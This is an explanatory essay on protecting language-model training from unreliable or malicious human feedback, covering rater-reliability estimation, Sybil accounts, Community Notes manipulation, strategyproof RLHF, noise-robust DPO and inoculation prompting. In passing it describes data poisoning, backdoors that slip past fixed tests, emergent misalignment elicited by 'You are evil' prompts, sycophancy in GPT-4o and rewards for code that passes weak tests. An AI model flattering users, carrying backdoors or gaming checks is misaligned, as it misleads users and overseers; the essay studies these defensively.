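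In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in and a shared server that detect test questions by exploiting how few there are. Workers who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the rest, so the overall quality of their work went up. That is reassuring about people who mainly want to get paid, but a malicious rater could use the same tool to pass every test and answer everything else falsely.

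### Estimating answers and reliability together

Test questions also require someone to find the right answers first. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates reliability without any known answers, from how raters agree and disagree on the same items. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer.
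2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing her votes with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

To see how the third step works, take three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, who must decide which of two functions is better. Before anyone votes, both are equally likely to be better. The first rater picks A and the other two pick B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the first rater is right is therefore

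0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A simple majority vote would have chosen B. At least six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to vote for B to outweigh her.

The method has to estimate these accuracies. Its first comparison with the majority vote rates the three at 82%, 76% and 76%. The weaker raters' estimates are too high because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. The first rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 52% of the time. With enough data, repeating the steps gradually moves the estimates toward 90%, 60% and 60%, which fit this pattern of agreement.

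The full method estimates a label-flip matrix for each rater, like the earlier one for good and bad answers, so it can distinguish a rater who calls too many comparisons ties from one who is too harsh.

### Reliability in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. Standard training treats a 3–2 vote between two answers exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method, RGPO, first uses Dawid-Skene to decide which answer is better and drops the comparisons that it estimates to be ties. It then gives the remaining comparisons more weight the more the reliable raters agree. The weight is

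½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, tanh is a function that rises smoothly and levels off at 1, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

The researchers tried RGPO on two small models, two datasets and three training methods. It raised scores on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, in 10 of the 12 combinations. Llama-3-8B trained on a dataset called MultiPref scored 43.7% with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with RGPO. Estimating the answers mattered more than the weights. The score was 45.4% without the weights, but 42.5% when the researchers kept the weights and replaced the estimated answers with uniform voting.

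On the HelpSteer2 data, Llama scored 36.9% before any of this training. One training method lowered its score to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised that to 26.1%, which was the largest gain but still left the model below its starting score. With DPO and RGPO it reached 36.7%. Only the third method improved on the starting score, reaching 40.0% without RGPO and 41.8% with it.

RGPO also classified more comparisons as ties than uniform voting did (29% versus 12% in MultiPref), so some of its benefit may come from training only on clear cases. Dropping the comparisons that raters were least sure about gave a smaller gain, to 45.2%.

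HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position on the list as one person, which means "Rater 3" could be many people. RGPO still helped, which suggests that some of the gain on this dataset has little to do with knowing which raters are reliable.

### When most users are trolls

In the example with three raters, Dawid-Skene has a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% and every inferred answer reversed. It produces exactly the same pattern of votes as the first. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the first solution, but it leads to the wrong one if most raters are trolls.

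Ilagan (2023) used this symmetry to help the developer in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, a reply to Ju and colleagues. He proposed having several users label each message and then applying latent class analysis, which uses the same alternation as Dawid-Skene. From the labels alone, the analysis sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user says "safe" in each group. A troll who reliably gives the wrong label is then as useful as a helper, because the developer can reverse the troll's labels.

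The votes can't show which group is the safe one, so Ilagan assumes it is the larger group, since a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time. The developer then has to trust the chatbot instead of the users. This also creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker who could fill the pool with unsafe messages would reverse every label.

Comparisons between two answers have no such majority, since A is as likely to be the better answer as B. But a developer who knows the solution except for whether it is reversed needs little outside information to settle that, just as a small trusted set is enough to choose from a short list of candidates. If the estimated labels are either 95% right or 95% wrong, the majority among three checked examples gives the correct direction more than 99% of the time.

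Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labeling each message. When 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, while a majority vote would nearly always be wrong. When the trolls instead gave random labels 95% of the time, the method was inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. With five honest users among 50, about 58% of the messages get no labels from an honest user. The labels on those messages are almost entirely random, so no method could recover much from them.

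Random assignment also hinders gaslight trolls, because a user who can't choose what to label can't supply only unsafe messages. Fitting the model requires each user to have used both labels, so the developer first has to drop any user who marks everything safe.

This approach requires more work from users. Each simulated user labeled about 20 messages, five times as many as if only one person had labeled each message. Real users may also have to read other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. Ilagan lacked the computing power to run the cross-validation filters on the same data, so nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

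### Raters who paste in a model's answers

Raters who copy their choices from the same chatbot agree with each other unusually often, so Dawid-Skene may score them as the best raters.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this with peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's. The developer has a chatbot answer the questions too. The method then looks at questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer, and computes

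score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

for pairs of raters. Agreement on different questions shows how often they would agree just by favoring the same option.

Suppose a chatbot chose A on 100 comparisons, but A is the better answer in 70 of them. Two honest raters, each right 85% of the time, agree 74.5% of the time when they judge the same comparison and 53.9% of the time when they judge different ones. Their score is the difference, about 0.21. A rater who copies the chatbot picks A every time, so he matches other raters as often on different comparisons as on the same one, and he scores zero even if his partner is also copying.

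The researchers replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, some of whom copied GPT-4 while others guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% would be no better than chance:

| Data | Counting agreements | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
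| Toxic comments | 60% | 85% | 91% |
| Preferences between answers | 65% | 68% | 85% |

These figures average over different mixes of cheaters. Dawid-Skene often did better when nobody used a chatbot. It also works well when cheaters are few or use different chatbots, because their answers then differ from most workers' answers. Some workers presumed honest scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they were given difficult questions, although some of the original workers may have been cheating too.

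The method assumes that cheaters use a model similar to the developer's. If the developer doesn't know which model they use, the researchers suggest testing several and keeping each rater's lowest score. The method also can't reliably catch a rater who forms her own opinion and then mixes it with the chatbot's. It suits tasks where human judgment is the standard. When the chatbot answers a hard factual question correctly, the main thing two raters share beyond its answer may be a misconception, and the method would reward them for it.

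Developers can also ask for a written reason and check it. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. No single check caught all nine, but written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

Estimates of how well checks detect AI-completed surveys vary widely. An AI agent that Westwood (2025) built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* passed 99.8% of quality checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a tool from the recruitment site Prolific flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. A Prolific researcher led that test, and no false alarms in 124 surveys is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about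 2%.

Where a developer recruits participants may matter as much as how it filters their data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI help in under 10% of answers from Prolific and over 80% from Mechanical Turk. Measures to discourage AI use reduced it but didn't necessarily improve the data.

### Sincere minorities

Dawid-Skene can reverse an honest dissenter's votes just as it reverses a diligent troll's, which is worse than ignoring them. Suppose the rater who prefers blunt answers when nine in ten prefer gentle ones disagrees with the estimated answer 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene then estimates her accuracy at 10%, so her vote for a blunt answer counts as evidence for the gentle one, as strong as a vote for the gentle answer from a rater with 90% accuracy.

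Whether her taste should count depends on why the developer hired her, but a developer who wants it to count can score her on questions of fact alone. Developers can also filter lightly. Coyne notes that Anthropic's early project banned only a few people whose work was very poor. The researchers hoped that, for the same effort, a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one they had checked more thoroughly.

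Filtering people by consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, keeps dissenters who answer consistently. But it can remove people who find the questions difficult, and they may not be a random sample of the public.

A low reliability score can also result from too little data. Huang and colleagues examined the MultiPref raters whose estimated reliability was below 0.4 and found that most had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Banning them would mainly have punished people for labeling few comparisons. A developer could instead start every rater at the average score and move away from it only as evidence accumulates.

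### Copied, bought and patient accounts

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose one person with an accuracy of 60% opens five accounts that always vote together. Their shared vote should count as odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, but Dawid-Skene treats it as five independent votes and gives it odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The error grows in the next round, because accounts that never disagree with each other look highly accurate.

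Researchers call duplicate accounts Sybil accounts. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes a defense that groups workers who give similar answers and then checks the groups with test questions. The survey warns that attackers may recognize the tests and disguise themselves.

Shared mistakes are a better sign of collusion than overall similarity, since two experts who are usually right will also agree. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will both be wrong on about 1% of them. If one such rater submits the same answers from two accounts, both accounts will be wrong on 10%.

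Some of an account's history may come from a previous user. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. Someone who buys an account with a good record may start with the trust that its first owner earned.

A patient attacker can also earn that trust himself. If he casts 200 honest votes and then 20 false ones, his overall accuracy is still 91%, but his accuracy over the last 40 votes is 50%, so a developer who gives more weight to recent work will notice him sooner. Repeated testing also helps. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that combining tests at the start with regular tests later kept quality higher than either did alone. But that study concerned workers whose effort varies,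 and they could tell which questions were tests, so a deliberate attacker could answer those questions well.

The hardest attacker to find is one who votes honestly except on one narrow topic. He might use five votes in every 100 to promote a false claim about one obscure company. His overall record would look excellent, and if nobody else rated answers about that company, the developer would see no conflicting votes.

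### Filters with the same blind spot

A filter that learns from users' data treats the mistakes most users share as correct. Suppose again that 60% of programmers leave out the check for an empty list because they share a false belief about their language. A model trained on all the programmers' code will predict that the check is absent, so a filter that removes examples that disagree with the model will remove the functions that include the check. The share of faulty functions in the training data rises from 60% to 100%. A filter that removes whole users will start with the programmers who most reliably include the check.

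Filtering may even improve the developer's measurements. A model that imitates the unfiltered data leaves out the check 60% of the time and matches a randomly chosen programmer's decision 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model trained on the filtered data always leaves it out and matches 60% of the time.

Bringing in other judges helps only if they don't share the raters' mistaken belief. Tesla's graders could remove the lapses they recognized, but not a habit of tailgating that looked normal to them. Test questions have the same weakness. If the person who writes the answers is wrong in the same way as the raters, careful programmers will fail the questions and look unreliable. Running the functions on an empty list would expose the mistake immediately, but only if someone thinks to try it.

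## Limiting what any one teacher can change

A developer who can't tell which teaching is bad can keep all of it in the data and limit how much any one person can change. The simplest way is to combine people's answers differently.

### Medians and caps

Suppose five raters score how blunt a chatbot should be from 0 to 100, and answer 68, 70, 71, 74 and 77. The mean is 72 and the median, or middle score, is 71. If the fifth rater answers 0 instead of 77, the mean falls to 56.6, but the median falls only to 70. Whatever she answers, the median stays between 70 and 71.

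This protection depends on the honest raters mostly agreeing. If their scores are 10, 10, 90, 90 and 90, changing a single 90 to 0 moves the median from 90 to 10. A median also doesn't correct systematic error. If all five raters score 20 points too low, the median is 20 points too low as well.

Developers can also limit how many ratings they count from each account. In Hillel and colleagues' poisoning experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 training examples. If all 200 had come from one account and the developer had counted only five, the attacker's share would have fallen from 10% to 0.3%. But an attacker with 40 accounts could submit five examples from each, and all 200 would count.

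A cap on each account's influence limits a person only if opening more accounts is difficult. X requires a verified phone number from people who rate its fact-checking notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that meeting this requirement costs about $3 a month per account, so 40 accounts would cost about $120 a month. Caps also discard work from prolific honest raters, such as the 20 or so people who at one stage had produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons.

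### Agreement across opposed groups

Extra accounts are less useful to an attacker if a system requires support from people who usually disagree. X's fact-checking program, Community Notes, works this way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

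rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- i_u is how generous rater u is.
- i_n is how helpful note n is to people of all viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The algorithm has no data on users' politics. It searches for the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the scale. Selvam and colleagues observe that the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. To appear on X, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

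Suppose raters belong to two camps, with f_u at 0.5 and −0.5, and that μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. With a very large number of ratings, the algorithm would reach these values:

| Who rates the note helpful | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both camps | 0.80 | 0 | yes |
| Everyone in the first camp and nobody in the second | 0.30 | 1.00 | no |
| Everyone in the first camp, while the second doesn't vote | 0.36 | 0.89 | no |

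In the last row, people rated the note 0.8 higher than usual. The algorithm can attribute this to the note's helpfulness or to a viewpoint that the note shares with its raters. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm attributes more of the difference to viewpoint. Another million votes from the same camp would not raise i_n above 0.36. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

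This method does not stop a false belief that both camps share. It also holds back a correct note if one camp rejects it.

When notes do appear, they reduce sharing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. It compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly but never got one. Notes reduced later reposts by 46%. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 12%, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

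### Slow notes and coordinated raters

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that X had published only 8.3% of notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of this delay comes from the protection against small groups. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on i_n works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

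i_n = average surplus × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and the surplus is how far a rating exceeds what the rater's generosity and viewpoint predict. A note with an average surplus of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. Laprevotte found about 179,000 unpublished notes that would have reached it if similar ratings had kept coming in. Among the older ones, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

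Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the support for several notes X has already published. On past data, notes that X also approved would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under this rule. The rule would also have added about 36,000 notes, which a sample of raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's rule published.

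Publishing notes sooner could make manipulation easier, and Community Notes is already vulnerable to it. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. When 12% of raters marked down every helpful note they saw, the algorithm published no helpful notes. It filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but these bad raters were numerous enough to change the verdicts. The 12% figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how honest people rate notes.

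Selvam and colleagues studied a subtler attack that exploits how the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past votes. A coordinated group has its accounts vote like political opponents, then has them all support the same note. In simulations, a small number of such accounts could get some mediocre notes published, but hardly any of the worst ones. The simulations included only the core model, not X's other safeguards, such as its detection of accounts that vote together.

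X responded by checking each note's score among people it had asked to rate notes. It holds a note back if this score differs too much from the score among all raters. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

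### Community Notes in 2026

The online publication Indicator (2025) reported that X's Community Notes program had 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes published per day by 86%. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026.

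People's ratings still decide which notes appear, but they now also help train X's AI writer. The AI writer chooses posts on which a note seems likely to succeed and deletes notes that raters seem unlikely to approve. This saves raters' time but could steer the writer away from subjects on which a true note would divide people.

Meta has adopted a similar system. After a year and a half in the United States, it had 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 notes, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

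### Making honesty the best strategy

A strategic rater exaggerates when doing so gets her a result she prefers. In the example with five scores, suppose the fifth rater wants a bluntness of 77. If the developer uses the mean, she can answer 100 instead of 77 and raise the mean from 72 to 76.6, almost what she wants. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the median.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples works like this, with brevity and warmth as illustrative qualities:

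1. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, and rater 2 only about warmth.
2. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.
3. If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, for a total of 1. B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2, so the method chooses A.
4. Rater 1 now pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. A appears to be worth 0 to her, so its total falls to 0.5.
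5. The method chooses B. Rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and rater 2 gets nothing.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Using a strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting, can also greatly reduce the group's benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k raters sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. Roughly, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for the group.

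They get around this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each quality, then takes the median across raters for each quality. It chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data.

This makes the method approximately strategyproof. With d qualities and n comparisons from each of k raters, the main terms in the guarantees are

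most a rater can gain by lying ≈ √(d/n)

shortfall from the best policy ≈ √(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. The shortfall is harder to control. With 100 raters (k) and ten qualities (d), k × √(d/n) falls below 1 only when each rater has made more than 100,000 comparisons (n). The formula is an upper limit that leaves out constants, so the method may need far fewer in practice, but someone who clicks a thumbs-up once a month provides almost nothing to estimate from.

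The guarantee also assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known qualities, which is a big simplification for a chatbot. It covers one person with one vote, so it doesn't stop someone with 40 accounts. And it encourages people to report their opinions honestly, which doesn't help if those opinions are wrong.

### Assuming that some labels are wrong

Random errors call for a different correction because nobody makes them on purpose. If a developer knows how often raters accidentally reverse their choices, the developer can adjust the training loss to compensate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for DPO.

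Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a comparison as the rater recorded it, and let L′ be the loss for the same comparison with the answers swapped. If raters reverse a share ε of their choices, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 × L − 0.33 × L′. Its average over the random reversals equals the loss the developer would have computed from correct labels. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident in every comparison but doesn't remove the bias.

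The correction depends on the assumed rate. Suppose 82% of raters really prefer answer A, as in the first example of a reward model, and 20% of all votes get reversed. The recorded share for A is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.82, or about 69%. The table shows what preference a model would learn with unlimited data:

| Assumed share of reversed votes | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 69% |
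| 10% | 74% |
| 20% (correct) | 82% |
| 30% | 98% |
| 35% | no limit |

If the developer assumes too low a rate, some of the error remains, and too high a rate makes the model overconfident. At an assumed rate of 35%, the formula gives a target preference above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers until something else stops it.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the preferences used to train a small model to write positive film reviews. The corrected method averaged 0.99 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO with clean data also averaged 0.99.

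This test favored the correction because the researchers had created exactly the kind of error it assumes. Nobody knows the true error rate in Anthropic's preference data, so they tried four values and found 10% worked best. The corrected method then improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. But they chose the rate using other comparisons from the same dataset, which presumably contain similar mistakes.

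A single error rate can't describe errors that cluster. If trolls reverse every comparison about one company, the error rate is 100% on that subject and may be close to zero elsewhere. A method that assumes a single rate would barely correct the false claims about the company and could make the model overconfident about everything else.

### Training on bad examples under a label

A developer can label training examples by quality instead of giving doubtful ones less weight, a method called conditioning on quality. The model sees a label such as "reviewed" or "unreviewed" with each example during training, and the developer supplies the "reviewed" label when people use the model.

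Suppose experts have reviewed 10% of the functions in a dataset. A needed check for an empty list is missing from 5% of the reviewed functions and 60% of the rest. A model that imitates the data without labels showing which functions were reviewed will leave out the check about 55% of the time. A model that learns from these labels perfectly will leave it out 5% of the time when the developer asks for reviewed code, and can still learn other things from the unreviewed functions. The method fails if the reviewers share the false belief that led the programmers to leave out the check.

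Inoculation prompting goes further by asking for the bad behavior during training. If the data contain insecure code, the developer adds an instruction to write insecure code, then removes it when people use the model. The developer wants the model to learn to write such code only when asked.

This could work because imitation training pushes the model toward an answer roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose the model writes an insecure line 1% of the time normally and 80% of the time when asked to. The push toward that line is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.20 with it, so training with the instruction changes the model much less.

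In *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training left less of it afterward. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before starting a training run.

A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), tested the method on the kind of insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. During training, the researchers told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterward, the model showed no broad misalignment when given no instructions or told to be helpful, honest and harmless. But telling it "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and even "You write secure code" brought out some of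 it.

Inoculation also fails if the instruction doesn't produce the behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened in its tests of emergent misalignment, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

The developer also has to know what is wrong with the data. For example, an instruction to write insecure code can't inoculate a model against unnoticed false claims about a bank.

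### Checks outside the learning rule

A developer can also limit bad teaching by changing when training happens, what a model must do before release, or who judges its answers. Each of these has a cost and leaves some bad teaching in place:

| Safeguard | What the developer gives up | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before training on new data | Speed | Shared mistakes, and attackers whose accounts look normal |
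| Fixed tests before release | Speed, and gains that the tests don't measure | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Staged release and rollback | Speed | Harm that users enjoy or can't see |
| An AI rater with written principles | Users' say | Mistakes in the principles or biases in the AI rater |
| Rewards for checkable results | Breadth | Faults that the check misses |

Waiting before training on user feedback helps because later events can show that the feedback was bad. After a month, the assistant's developer can see whether a programmer kept the code she accepted and whether an account that upvoted an answer turned out to be fake. But the assistant will also learn about a new programming library a month late. Cursor uses a five-hour cycle, which lets its model learn sooner but leaves less time to discover bad feedback.

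Fixed tests easily miss rare problems. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, a test with 200 questions has only an 18% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 questions. These figures apply only if the questions resemble real use. A test of any size will miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger.

In a staged release, a small share of users, such as 1%, get the new model first, so a fault reaches only them if the developer notices it before expanding the release. But the developer may miss the fault if users' reactions are the only evidence. For example, the people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it. OpenAI now treats some behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when users respond well.

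Rollback restores the old weights but leaves the bad feedback in the dataset, so the next version can learn the same behavior unless the developer finds and removes that feedback. Rollback also can't undo what people did on the model's advice.

Developers can stop relying on users' judgments altogether. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes principles, an AI model uses them to choose between answers, and its choices train the reward model. This prevents trolls from skewing the comparisons, but it also keeps ordinary users from teaching the model that its answers are too long. A bias in the AI rater can also affect every comparison, while one careless human rater among 40 affects a fortieth of them.

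When a program can check the model's output, the developer can reward passing that check instead of relying on user feedback. Users' false beliefs and fake accounts don't affect whether a function crashes, but someone still has to write the tests. If the developer takes them from users' projects, programmers who wrongly think the language handles empty lists probably won't have tested for one, and the model will get full reward for code that crashes on an empty list.
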